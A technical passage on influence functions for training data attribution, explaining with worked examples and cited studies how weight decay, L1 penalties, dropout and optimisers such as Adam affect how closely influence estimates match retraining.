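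Since the shift is the same for every example, it doesn't change their order from most negative to most positive. It doesn't change the LDS either, because that test uses subsets of equal size. But it can change which examples appear helpful or harmful, and which have the largest absolute scores. A leave-one-out test therefore needs to treat the penalty the same way in the formula and in retraining.

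### An error bound for convex models

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) kept the penalty fixed and studied how accurate influence functions are when many examples are removed at once. They analysed models with convex loss and used logistic regression in their experiments. They split the error into the difference between the influence estimate and a Newton step, and the difference between the Newton step and full retraining. The Newton step uses the same gradients as the influence function, but computes the curvature from only the remaining examples instead of the full dataset. It is the group version of the leverage correction.

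For the removal of k out of n examples, the difference between the Newton step's prediction and the actual effect is at most

n k² C_f C_H C_ℓ² / (σ + α)³.

Here σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the summed losses, before the penalty. C_f bounds how fast the predicted quantity changes with the parameters, C_H bounds how fast each example's Hessian changes, and C_ℓ is the size of the largest training gradient. If the loss is quadratic, C_H is zero and the Newton step is exact.

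When the data leave some direction almost flat, σ is close to zero. Because of the cube, doubling α then divides the bound by nearly eight if the other quantities stay the same. They may change slightly, since a stronger penalty makes the model fit worse and can enlarge the gradients. In the three-point example, the largest gradient grew from 2.14 to 2.86.

The bound also shows why the effect of removing a group is harder to estimate than the effect of removing one example. If α grows in proportion to the dataset, the bound for removing one example shrinks as 1/n², usually faster than the effect itself. But if k is a fixed share of the dataset, such as 10%, the bound does not shrink as n grows.

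The rest of the error is the difference between the Newton step and the influence function. Koh and colleagues bound it for a two-class linear classifier when the group consists of copies of one example. The Newton step's predicted change in the model's output on a test example is then between 1 and 1 + σ_max/α times the influence estimate, where σ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the unpenalised Hessian. The same algebra applies to least squares. In the three-point example, σ_max and α are both 14, so the exact change is at most twice the estimate. The actual ratios are 1.04, 1.17 and 1.47.

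As α grows, this range narrows towards 1. The estimates then have nearly the right size, and their ranking improves because the formula underestimates every example's influence by a similar factor. As α approaches zero, the upper limit grows without bound.

No such range exists for groups of different examples. Koh and colleagues built a dataset of 120 points with 60 features, used a very weak penalty, and chose pairs of points for which the influence estimate and the Newton step could have opposite signs.

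Estimated and actual effects correlated much more strongly on real data. The experiments removed groups of between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples from each of five datasets, with many of the groups chosen to be as disruptive as possible. The Spearman correlations ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, although the estimates were often far too small. The penalties, chosen by cross-validation, were weak compared with σ_max, so the theory does not explain why the correlations were so high.

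Koh and colleagues then varied the penalty on four datasets, retraining for every group at every value. The correlation generally rose with the penalty for the test prediction, the test loss and the loss on the removed examples. This is good evidence that a penalty improves fidelity in logistic regression, but the result may not hold for neural networks, where a penalty also affects which minimum training reaches.

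### What weight decay changes in a network

The two-layer version of the line, with its slope written as θ₁θ₂, shows how weight decay can help. Without a penalty, the loss is flat in one direction. With 0.05(θ₁² + θ₂²) added to the average loss, the penalty for a given slope is smallest when the factors have equal size, so training settles on two equal factors with a slope of 0.55. The Hessian's eigenvalues there are 5.13 and 0.2.

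The flat direction is gone, so the Hessian is invertible without damping. An unbalanced network would also end up with a much lower largest eigenvalue, because the curvature depends on the size of the factors. Weight decay can therefore reduce the curvature of a deep network even though the penalty itself adds to every eigenvalue.

The effect on the slope also depends on the architecture. With equal factors, the penalty is 0.1 times the absolute value of the slope, but in the one-layer model an L2 penalty depends on the square of the slope. The same weight decay can therefore change the examples' true influence differently in two networks that can represent the same lines.

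Weight decay can also help classifiers converge. A network that already labels every training example correctly can usually lower its cross-entropy further by scaling up its outputs, so without weight decay it may never reach a minimum. With weight decay, the penalty for larger parameters eventually outweighs the reduction in cross-entropy.

A penalty can also make retraining from a cold start and a warm start reach the same parameters, but the influence estimate may still be poor. In the earlier example with points A and B, removing A raised its loss by 0.125 after a cold start and by nothing after a warm start. Adding the weak penalty 0.05(θ₁² + θ₂²) to half the sum of squared errors leaves a single minimum, so removing A raises its loss by 0.089 from either start. The influence function predicts a rise of only 0.004, because A has a leverage of 0.84.

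Bae and colleagues found that weight decay reduces all five parts of the mismatch, but they object to how earlier studies used it. Strong penalties and very long training bring retraining closer to the influence estimate, though developers do not usually train networks that way. High fidelity under those conditions may therefore be weak evidence of high fidelity in an ordinary network.

### Fidelity with and without weight decay

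Basu and colleagues compared networks trained with and without weight decay. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, trained on the Iris dataset, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual loss changes was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without. The influence function's predictions of how far the parameters would move when the network was retrained were also much less accurate without weight decay.

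The two runs differed in damping as well as weight decay. Because the Hessian was singular without weight decay, Basu and colleagues added damping of 0.001 to that run. They did not report whether heavier damping would have raised the correlation, so some of the gap between the runs may come from the choice of damping.

Results for the larger networks are mixed. The table shows the Pearson and then the Spearman correlation for the test image with the highest loss, both with a weight-decay factor of 0.001 and without weight decay.

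| Network | MNIST, with | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.95 / 0.87 | 0.41 / 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.83 / 0.51 | 0.18 / 0.12 | 0.81 / 0.69 | 0.19 / 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 / 0.44 | 0.38 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.79 / 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 / 0.26 | 0.21 / 0.11 | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.75 / 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 / 0.26 | 0.14 / 0.11 | 0.64 / 0.42 | 0.72 / 0.69 |
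| ResNet-50 | 0.24 / 0.22 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.46 / 0.36 | 0.32 / 0.14 |

The small CNN and LeNet did much better with weight decay. LeNet's Pearson correlation on MNIST is 0.83 with weight decay and 0.18 without, and the gap on CIFAR-10 is almost as large. But VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet-18 did better on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, on both measures.

Each correlation comes from only 40 training images, so chance could explain a gap as large as the one between 0.67 and 0.79. It could also explain the other two reversals and the gains for the deeper networks on MNIST, but the differences for the small CNN and LeNet are too large to be due to chance. The table therefore supports a clear benefit from weight decay in the two smallest networks, but the effect in deeper ones is uncertain. The test images may also differ between the runs with and without weight decay.

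The amount of weight decay also matters, and the best value may differ between networks. In a deeper network, raising the factor from 0.03 to 0.075 increased the Spearman correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. But in the small CNN, trained on a tenth of MNIST, fidelity began to fall once the factor passed 0.01.

Basu and colleagues do not explain the decline in the small CNN. It may occur because strong weight decay makes the true effects too small to measure. In the three-point example, raising the penalty from 7θ² to 700θ² makes the effect of removing (2, 2) about 40 times smaller. Unless retraining noise shrinks as much, the measured correlation will fall even if the estimates are just as good.

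### The repeated Iris test

Epifano and colleagues compared a weight-decay factor of 0.005 with no weight decay in their 50-run Iris experiment. They also tried two other ways of making training more stable, averaging the parameters over training and using Bayesian networks. Bayesian networks learn a probability distribution for each weight, and their loss includes a form of regularisation.

They write that influence estimates were more accurate in the regularised models, and most accurate in the Bayesian networks. However, their analysis of variance showed no significant difference in correlation between the model types. The apparent gain from weight decay is therefore much less certain than the gap between 0.97 and 0.508 suggests.

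As with depth, the result applies only to last-layer scores. Weight decay could still benefit whole-network scores, where it can also remove competing minima.

The experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10 used weight decay of 0.001 for all the standard networks, which was not enough to produce good estimates in LeNet or VGG13. The Bayesian versions did not do significantly better than the other large networks. Every network had some form of regularisation, so the experiment does not show whether the results would have been worse without it.

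### Whether networks' rankings change

These experiments measure fidelity separately at each level of weight decay. None of them compares the most influential examples across networks trained with different amounts of weight decay, so they do not show how often the reversal in the three-point example happens in practice.

The hyperparameter sweep by Wang and colleagues does not fill this gap, because the "regularization" it varies is damping. Their review of earlier work also uses the term for the penalty studied by Koh and colleagues, which, unlike damping, changes the model. A good value for damping may not be a good value for the penalty.

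## L1 regularisation and dropout

An L1 penalty adds the absolute values of the parameters to the training loss instead of their squares. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a model at each training step. Both can shrink parameters much as an L2 penalty does, but both cause problems for the influence formula. The L1 penalty has no derivative at zero, where it pushes many parameters. Dropout makes the training loss random, so gradients computed with dropout switched off aren't gradients of the loss that training minimised.

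### Why parameters at zero have no influence

With an L1 penalty, the training loss is

Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + α Σⱼ |θⱼ|.

The slope of |θ| is −1 below zero and +1 above it, so |θ| has no derivative at zero, and its second derivative is zero everywhere else. A parameter stays at exactly zero unless moving it lowers the examples' summed losses faster than it raises the penalty, which requires the slope of the summed losses to be steeper than α. Linear regression with an L1 penalty, called the lasso, therefore sets many coefficients to zero, while an L2 penalty only shrinks them.

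For a line through the origin with slope θ, fitted to (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 1), the derivative of the summed losses is −8 at θ = 0. An L1 penalty of α|θ| therefore gives a flat line if α is 8 or more. If α is 4, the best slope is (8 − 4)/14, or about 0.286.

Suppose a training example now gets slightly more or less weight. If a parameter is not zero, the penalty still pulls on it with the same force α, so the penalty adds nothing to the curvature. If a parameter is zero and the slope of the losses along it is below α, a small enough change in weight keeps that slope below α, and the parameter stays where it is. Its rate of change is zero, so only the set S of nonzero parameters enters the formula:

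influence score = (1/n) · ∇L(t, θ̂)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ̂), using only the entries for S.

Here H is the Hessian of the average loss without the penalty. The penalty still affects the scores because it moves the minimum and determines which parameters are in S.

Öllerer, Croux and Alfons (2015), in *The Influence Function of Penalized Regression Estimators*, derived this result for the lasso in two ways. First, they extended the explicit solution for a single coefficient to several by updating one coefficient at a time. Second, they replaced |θ| with the smooth function θ tanh(Kθ), which approaches |θ| as K grows, and took the limit of the ordinary influence function. As K grows, the curvature of this function increases near zero and vanishes elsewhere, so the inverse Hessian gives parameters near zero less and less weight. In this respect, an L1 penalty acts like infinite damping on the parameters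 at zero and no damping on the others.

Avella-Medina (2017), in *Influence functions for penalized M-estimators*, generalised the smoothing approach by defining the influence function for a non-differentiable penalty as the limit of the influence functions for a sequence of approximating estimators. The definition covers the lasso and the adaptive lasso, which gives each coefficient its own penalty strength. *The Adaptive τ-Lasso* (2023) follows the same steps for an outlier-resistant version of the lasso. *High-dimensional outlier detection and variable selection via adaptive weighted mean regression* (2023) proves, for another penalised estimator, that the limit is the same whichever smooth penalties are used.

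### How much the penalty changes in a simple regression

Öllerer and colleagues compared the influence functions of ordinary least squares, an L2 penalty, the lasso and SCAD, a penalty that shrinks small coefficients but not large ones. In a regression with one coefficient, whose true value was 1.5, and a penalty strength of 0.1, the four influence functions looked almost identical. This is not surprising, because the lasso penalty only lowered the coefficient from 1.5 to 1.4. They add that the differences can be substantial for some combinations of penalty and coefficient.

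The choice of loss function mattered more than the penalty. With squared error, a point's influence grows without limit as the point moves away from the fitted line. Tukey's biweight, a loss that levels off for large errors, limits the influence of distant points. Switching to such a loss can therefore change which examples have the most influence, even if the penalty stays the same.

When the true coefficient was zero, the lasso's influence function was zero for every possible point. Öllerer and colleagues checked this by adding one point to a sample and refitting. The coefficient stayed at zero unless the added point lay very far from the other data, where they saw small changes that they attribute to the limited sample size. The influence function cannot predict these changes because it describes an infinitesimal change in weight, which is never enough to move the coefficient off zero.

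They also kept the penalty strength fixed. People often choose it from the data, so removing an example could also change the model by changing the strength chosen. Their formula leaves out this effect, as do the other calculations here.

### When a removal changes which parameters are zero

Suppose we add a fourth point, (2, −1), to the three, and α is 7. The sum of the products xy is 6, less than α, so the fitted slope is zero and so are all four influence estimates. But removing the fourth point actually raises the sum to 8 and the slope to (8 − 7)/14, or 0.071.

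Removing a training point can also push a parameter to zero. With the original three points and an α of 5, the slope is 0.214, and removing (2, 2) reduces it to zero. The influence function predicts a change of −0.224, which happens to be close to the true −0.214. The leverage correction makes the prediction worse, changing it to −0.314. That would make the slope negative, because the correction ignores the kink in the L1 penalty that stops the slope at zero.

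Wilson, Kasy and Mackey (2020), in *Approximate Cross-validation*, studied how much such switches matter. Leave-one-out cross-validation retrains a model without each example in turn and averages the losses on the omitted examples. Influence functions can approximate this average without retraining. For smooth penalties, and under conditions on the curvature, they proved that the approximation error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², where n is the number of examples.

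They built a one-parameter counterexample for the L1 version, which uses only the nonzero parameters. They chose the penalty so that the parameter is zero but exactly at the threshold of becoming positive. In a large dataset, removing any example from the lower half of the values moves the parameter off zero, although every influence estimate is zero. The error in the average loss is about 1/(4n), which is much larger than 1/n² and of the same order as the usual effect of removing one example.

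To fix this, they handle each removal by minimising a quadratic approximation to the loss on the remaining examples plus the exact L1 penalty. This method, called a proximal Newton step, can move parameters to or from zero. In the example with an α of 5, it correctly gives a flat line after (2, 2) is removed. With this method, the guarantee of a 1/n² error also holds for L1 penalties, provided that the penalised loss is sufficiently curved.

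Wilson and colleagues tested three approximations on L1-penalised logistic regression with 150 examples and 151 parameters:

- the influence function on the nonzero parameters
- a Newton step on the same parameters, which includes the leverage correction
- the proximal Newton step.

With a strong enough penalty, the influence function, the ordinary Newton step and the proximal step all closely matched exact cross-validation. As the penalty weakened, the influence function became extremely inaccurate. The ordinary Newton step also got worse, and its relative error exceeded 100% at very small penalties. The proximal step remained much more accurate.

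The comparison helps separate two sources of error, leverage and the kink. Leverage is high in this test and causes part of the influence function's error. The ordinary Newton step corrects for leverage but cannot switch parameters on or off, so its remaining error probably comes from the kink. The test measured the average loss over all removals, so it does not show how often the formula ranked individual examples wrongly.

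The proximal step can also lose accuracy when the penalty is weak. In estimating which genes vary together on three biological datasets, it was 14 to 27 times as fast as exact cross-validation, with relative errors below 0.02. When Wilson and colleagues halved the penalty on one dataset, the relative error rose to 0.137. They explain that the method relies on curvature in the loss, which a weaker penalty reduces.

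### Rounding off the kink

A simpler remedy is to replace the kink with a smooth curve when computing influence. Koh and Liang did this for the support vector machine described earlier, whose kink is in the loss instead of the penalty. Their influence estimates stayed highly correlated with the results of retraining over a wide range of curve widths. They note that the loss resembles the ReLU, a common neural network activation function that also has a kink at zero.

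Rounding is less reliable for an L1 penalty. Wilson and colleagues analysed a penalty that replaces the kink with a short parabola. The ordinary influence formula then applies, but the curvature jumps where the parabola meets the straight part. If a dataset places the parameter at this join, the error is again proportional to 1/n. The parabola therefore has to be wide enough to cover the whole distance the parameter moves when an example is removed, but with a very wide parabola the penalty no longer resembles the one used in training.

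### The loss that dropout minimises

At each training step, dropout sets each input or hidden unit to zero with probability δ, the dropout rate. It multiplies the remaining values by 1/(1 − δ), so every value stays the same on average. The random pattern of zeros is called a mask. Dropout is normally off when the trained model makes predictions.

Since each step uses a new mask, training aims to minimise the average loss over masks,

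F(θ) = Σᵢ E[L(zᵢ, θ, m)],

where m is a mask and E is the average over all masks. At a minimum of F, the examples' average gradients sum to zero. Their gradients with dropout off generally do not, because the loss of the full model differs from the average loss of the masked models.

The influence formula relies on gradients that sum to zero, so for a model trained with dropout, the training example's gradient and the Hessian must both be averaged over dropout masks. The target gradient should instead be computed with dropout off when the aim is to explain the model's ordinary predictions, because those are also made with dropout off.

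Even this version is an idealisation, because actual training keeps drawing new masks, so the parameters fluctuate around the minimum of F unless the learning rate shrinks. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) notes that there has been little theory of training with dropout when the random masks are not averaged out.

### Dropout as a weighted L2 penalty

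For linear regression with dropout on the inputs, the average over masks has an exact formula. Let ξⱼ be the random factor that multiplies input j. It is 1/(1 − δ) with probability 1 − δ and zero otherwise, so its mean is 1 and its variance is δ/(1 − δ). An average squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance, which gives

E[½(y − Σⱼ θⱼxⱼξⱼ)²] = ½(y − Σⱼ θⱼxⱼ)² + ½ · δ/(1 − δ) · Σⱼ θⱼ²xⱼ².

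The first term is the ordinary loss. The second term, summed over the training examples, is an L2 penalty whose strength for each parameter is proportional to the sum of that parameter's squared inputs. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) extended this result to a wider family of models that includes logistic regression.

The dropout penalty comes from the training examples, so removing an example also removes its share of the penalty. This does not happen with an ordinary L2 penalty of fixed strength. Examples with larger inputs have larger shares, so the dropout penalty can change how examples rank by influence. If the shares were equal, every influence score for a target would shift by the same amount, as the previous section showed.

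### One line with three sets of influence scores

For the three points, a dropout rate of 1/2 makes δ/(1 − δ) equal to 1, so the penalty is ½ × 14θ², or 7θ². This is the L2 penalty from the previous section, which gave a slope of 0.286. An L1 penalty with an α of 4 gives the same slope. The table shows how much removing each point changes the slope.

| Point removed | L2, estimated | L2, exact | L1, estimated | L1, exact | Dropout, estimated | Dropout, exact |
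|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.026 | −0.026 | −0.051 | −0.055 | −0.015 | −0.016 |
| (2, 2) | −0.102 | −0.119 | −0.204 | −0.286 | −0.061 | −0.086 |
| (3, 1) | −0.015 | −0.023 | −0.031 | −0.086 | +0.077 | +0.214 |

The most influential point is (2, 2) with the L1 or L2 penalty, but (3, 1) with dropout. The trained model is the same line in all three cases, so finding the most influential examples requires knowing how the model was trained as well as its parameters.

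The L1 estimates are exactly twice the L2 estimates, because the L1 penalty adds no curvature. They are also less accurate. They rank (1, 1) above (3, 1), but (3, 1) ranks second by exact change. This error comes from leverage rather than the L1 penalty's kink at zero, since removing (2, 2) only just brings the slope to zero and the other two removals leave it positive.

The positive sign for (3, 1) under dropout comes from the masks. Half the time, dropout sets the point's input to zero, and the point does not pull on the slope. The rest of the time, dropout doubles the input to 6, where the line's height is 1.71. This is above the target of 1, so the point pulls the slope down. With dropout off, the point seems to pull the slope up, as it does with the L2 penalty.

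Computing influence with dropout off would therefore give the wrong answer. The three gradients would sum to −4 instead of zero. Combined with the dropout-off curvature of 14, they would give the L1 estimates in the table, which make (2, 2) the most influential point and have the wrong sign for (3, 1).

Damped influence scores computed with dropout off can estimate how the full model would respond to fitting an example less well, because the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) does not require the trained parameters to minimise the training loss. The scores do not estimate the result of retraining with dropout.

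### Beyond linear regression

In logistic regression, the dropout penalty has no equally simple exact form. Wager and colleagues approximate it by

½ · δ/(1 − δ) · Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ²θⱼ²,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of one class for example i. They found this approximation generally accurate, although it is too high for probabilities near 0.5 and too low for very confident predictions.

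An example's share of the penalty now also depends on how confident the model is. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but 0.0099 at 0.99. The label does not appear in the penalty, so the penalty contributes equally to the gradients of two examples with identical inputs but different labels, and any difference between their influence scores comes from the ordinary loss.

Under dropout, an example in which a feature is zero adds no penalty to that feature's parameter, so features that are rare but useful can have large parameters. Wager and colleagues simulated a task with 50 useful features, each present in 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless ones that were always present. With 75 training examples, accuracy on test examples that contained a useful feature was 0.73 with dropout and 0.66 with an L2 penalty. They did not measure influence, but if dropout lets a model rely more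 on a rare feature, the few training examples that contain it may well have a larger true effect.

Dropout on hidden units has a different effect, because its strength depends on the architecture. Suppose k hidden units without an activation function together compute the line's slope θ, with a dropout rate of 1/2. The penalty is smallest, at 7θ²/k, when every unit contributes equally to the slope. The best slope is half the unpenalised slope with one unit and ten elevenths of it with ten. The same dropout rate can therefore change the examples' true influence a great deal in a narrow network and very little in a wide one.

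### What is known about deep networks

There is very little evidence on L1 and dropout in deep networks. None of the experiments described here trains deep networks at several L1 strengths or dropout rates and compares their influence scores with the results of retraining. They also don't show how often the most influential examples change. The results above come from linear models, and they show what can happen in a deep network, but not how large the effects are.

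An L1 penalty causes another problem in deep networks. With plain gradient descent, a parameter that should be zero usually jumps back and forth across zero, because the penalty moves it by a fixed amount at each step (the learning rate times α). Automatic differentiation then finds no curvature from the penalty, so the influence formula treats the parameter as free to move. In the example of three points with an α of 9, the correct slope is zero, and removing any one point leaves it there. But at a slope of 0.0001, the formula gives changes of about −0.07, −0.29 and −0.21. To avoid this error, the user has to choose a cut-off below which a parameter counts as zero.

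Two lines of research use dropout masks to estimate influence. *Efficient Estimation of Influence of a Training Instance* (Kobayashi, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) introduced turn-over dropout, which gives every training example its own fixed mask. The example updates only the half of the network that its mask leaves on. Flipping the mask selects the other half, which was never trained on that example. The example's estimated influence on a target is the target's loss on the half that was not trained on the example minus its loss on the half that was.

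This method needs only two forward passes per training example and no Hessian. Scoring 10,000 examples for BERT took 35 seconds, compared with 10 minutes for Koh and Liang's method. But the two halves start from different parameters and learn from different mixtures of the other examples, so their losses would differ somewhat even if the example had no effect.

The method also changes the model it is meant to explain. Kobayashi and colleagues reported that BERT's accuracy on a movie-review task fell from 90.0% to 88.3% with 5,000 training examples, but only from 90.5% to 90.2% with 20,000. VGGNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.0% to 86.2%, and adding ordinary dropout brought it back to 91.3%. They used the fixed masks in VGGNet only after the eleventh layer, so all examples could still affect the earlier layers. *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient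 Influence Estimation* (2021) prevents this by applying the masks to every layer, and uses the altered network to estimate self-influence. However, this makes the network less like the one a developer would normally train.

Kobayashi and colleagues mainly test whether the estimates are useful, not whether they match leave-one-out retraining. In one test, they trained BERT on movie reviews and evaluated it on electronics reviews. Removing the 1% of training examples with the most harmful estimated influence raised accuracy from 77.0% to 78.3%, while removing a random 1% gave 76.8%. These are averages of four runs, and the 77.0% has a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so the gain is suggestive but not certain.

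Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, trained a network once, used ordinary dropout to apply different random masks to it, and averaged the influence scores computed under each mask. They wanted the benefit of averaging over separately trained models while training fewer of them. For an MLP trained on 5,000 MNIST images with a dropout rate of 0.1, influence functions with masks on one model matched the linear datamodeling score (LDS) of an average over ten separately trained models. For TRAK, five models with masks did better than 25 without them on three image-classification tasks.

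Averaging over masks may produce this gain by cancelling noise in the scores, as Deng and colleagues intended. It may also bring the gradients closer to those of the loss that training minimised. A variant of TRAK that uses masks only for the factor measuring how badly the model fits each training example performed about as well as using them everywhere, which is consistent with both explanations. With dropout off, this factor can be close to zero for an example that the network still often gets wrong under a mask. All the experiments used a dropout rate of 0.1, at which δ/(1 − δ) is only 0.11, so they do not show how the gain would change at higher rates.

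## Optimiser, learning rate and number of training steps

Regularisation changes the loss that training minimises, whereas the optimiser, learning rate and number of steps control how the parameters move across that loss. If the loss has a single minimum and training reaches it, these three choices don't affect influence. For example, every optimiser that converges fits the same line to (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 1), and the same line to any two of those points, so the true effect of removing a point and its influence score stay the same.

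Neural networks usually meet neither condition. The optimiser then helps determine which of many minima the network approaches, and the effect of a training example depends on how many steps the network has trained for.

### Different minima from the same data

Suppose a model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and has two training points, A and B. A has inputs (1, 0) and target 1, and B has inputs (1, 2) and target 5. Only θ = (1, 2) fits both points. Plain gradient descent and Adam both end there. Adam is an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the typical recent size of its gradient.

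Without A, any parameters with θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 5 fit B perfectly. The gradient of B's loss is always twice as large for θ₂ as for θ₁. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent therefore moves θ₂ twice as far as θ₁ and arrives at (1, 2) again, so removing A does not change the result. Adam rescales the two steps to be equal, so it arrives at (1.67, 1.67), and the loss on A rises from 0 to 0.22.

Both optimisers produce the same model from the full data, but removing A changes the model only under Adam. As in the earlier example, the model fits A perfectly, so A's self-influence is zero in both cases. No formula that uses only the trained parameters and the data could give the right answer for both optimisers.

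The learning rate can also rule out some minima, because gradient descent, like LiSSA, cannot settle where the largest curvature exceeds 2 divided by the step size. In the two-layer version of the line, where the slope is written as θ₁θ₂, the largest curvature is 5.3 at the minimum with equal factors and 152 at the minimum with factors 0.1 and 5.71. With a learning rate of 0.05 the limit is 40, so gradient descent cannot settle at the unbalanced minimum. Both minima give the same line, so influence is the same at both. In a larger network, minima with different curvature may give different predictions, and different training examples may matter at each.

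### Differentiating the training run

Unrolling replaces the condition that the gradient is zero with the actual sequence of training steps. Give example z a little extra weight ε throughout a run of gradient descent with learning rate η:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η[∇R(θₜ) + ε ∇L(z, θₜ)].

Let dₜ be the rate at which θₜ changes as ε grows from zero. Differentiating the step gives

dₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) dₜ − η ∇L(z, θₜ), with d₀ = 0,

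where Hₜ is the Hessian at step t. The second term is the push that z gives at this step. The first term carries forward the pushes from earlier steps, and it shrinks them in directions where the loss curves upward, because the other examples pull the parameters back. Removing z means setting ε to −1/n, so after T steps the estimated change in the parameters is −d_T/n. Its dot product with the target gradient is the unrolled influence score.

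This derivation requires a record of the training run, but not a minimum, a convex loss or an inverse Hessian. It still extrapolates linearly from a tiny change in a training example's weight to the example's full removal.

If the loss is quadratic, Hₜ is the same matrix H at every step. If the gradient of z also stays constant at g, the pushes form a geometric series:

−d_T = η [I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + … + (I − ηH)^(T−1)] g = H⁻¹ [I − (I − ηH)^T] g.

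The exponent T is the number of steps. If the learning rate is low enough for the run to converge, (I − ηH)^T approaches zero as T grows, which leaves H⁻¹g, as in the ordinary influence function. In a shorter run, a direction with curvature μ has a weight of [1 − (1 − ημ)^T]/μ instead of 1/μ.

The earlier two-parameter example has curvatures of 10 and 0.1, a target gradient of (1, 1), and training gradients of (6, 0) for a and (0, 0.1) for b. The unrolled scores below are for a learning rate of 0.05 and omit the factor 1/n.

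| Steps | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 183 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

Training converges within ten steps along the steep direction but takes hundreds along the flat one. Example a is therefore more influential in a short run, and b in a long one. With a learning rate ten times lower, b takes about ten times as many steps to reach the same score.

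LiSSA gave the same scores for this example, but in that case stopping after 100 steps left an error in the inverse. Here the 100 steps are the training run, so b has less effect on the final model than the ordinary influence function estimates.

As with LiSSA, stopping after T steps acts roughly like damping of 1/(ηT). Where the curvature equals 1/(ηT), though, damping keeps half of the original weight, while a short run keeps about 63%. For 100 steps, the matching damping of 0.2 gives b a score of 0.33 instead of 0.39.

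### A point whose effect changes sign during training

Real gradients change during training because the model fits the examples better. The line through the origin shows how much this can matter. Its slope starts at zero, and gradient descent updates it using the average loss and a learning rate of 0.1. The table shows how much removing (3, 1) changes the slope after a given number of steps.

| Steps | Exact change | Unrolled estimate | Influence function |
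|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.100 | −0.100 | −0.043 |
| 2 | −0.103 | −0.073 | +0.049 |
| 4 | −0.007 | +0.037 | +0.123 |
| 10 | +0.268 | +0.147 | +0.152 |
| 100 | +0.429 | +0.153 | +0.153 |

At first every point pulls the slope up from zero, so removing (3, 1) makes the slope rise more slowly. Later the line passes above (3, 1), the point pulls the slope down, and removing the point raises the slope. The true influence of this point changes sign between the fourth and fifth steps.

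After two steps, the unrolled estimate has the right sign, but the influence-function estimate has the wrong sign because it uses only the current gradient and ignores the earlier one. By step 100 the two estimates agree, but both are too small by a factor of 2.8 because of the leverage error described in the first section, which unrolling does not remove.

### SGD-influence, TracIn, SOURCE and MAGIC

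Most networks train on small random batches, a procedure known as stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD-influence, which Hara, Nitanda and Maehara introduced in 2019, applies unrolling to the batches and learning rates of the recorded run. If example z takes part in step s, the estimated effect of leaving it out of that step is

ηₛ ∇L(t, θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) ∇L(z, θₛ),

where t is the target and each H is the Hessian of one batch's loss. If the update averages over the batch, the result also needs dividing by the batch size.

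Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested a faster version that scores every training example by working backwards through the run once. It replaces each Hessian with the batch's empirical Fisher matrix, which they call a Gauss-Newton approximation.

TracIn is a simpler sum of gradient products with no curvature term, so it does not account for how later steps shrink or amplify an example's effect on the parameters. In the two-parameter example with constant gradients, the products weighted by the learning rate sum to 30 for a and 0.5 for b after 100 steps, and to 300 and 5 after 1,000, so a's score stays 60 times b's however long training lasts. TracIn effectively measures how much the target's loss drops at the steps that use an example, which differs from the effect of removing that example.

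*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* introduced SOURCE, a method between the full calculation and the influence function, to avoid storing every step. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each one, so the geometric series above gives the segment's contribution. It then multiplies this by the shrinkage from all later segments. With a single segment in the two-parameter example, SOURCE reproduces the table of scores for a and b. Its accuracy on a real network depends on how much the gradients and curvature change within a segment.

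MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead differentiates through the whole recorded training run without approximating its curvature. It still calculates the effect of an infinitesimal change in a training example's weight, so it would also give +0.153 for the last row of the three-point table. Deng and colleagues exclude it from their error analysis and suggest it for later study.

### How Adam changes the calculation

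Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter: m, the average of its recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. With g for the batch gradient, each step sets

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²,

and then moves the parameter by −η m/(√v + e), where e is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero, which these formulas omit.) The factor 1/(√v + e) is the preconditioner. It enlarges the steps of parameters whose gradients are usually small.

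Adam's two moving averages, m and v, both affect influence. With the usual β₁ of 0.9, m passes only a tenth of an example's gradient into the first step, and about half within seven steps. The example also raises or lowers v, which changes the size of later steps for all other examples. With β₂ at 0.999, half of that change in v remains after about 700 steps.

If the preconditioner stayed fixed, it would affect the timing but not the final result. Scaling a parameter's steps by p changes the weight of a direction with curvature μ to [1 − (1 − ηpμ)^T]/μ, which still approaches 1/μ as T grows. In the two-parameter example, setting p to 10 for the flat direction makes b overtake a at step 18 instead of step 183. Flat directions often have small gradients, so examples like b may become influential much earlier with Adam than with SGD.

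### Why AdamW's weight decay is not an L2 penalty

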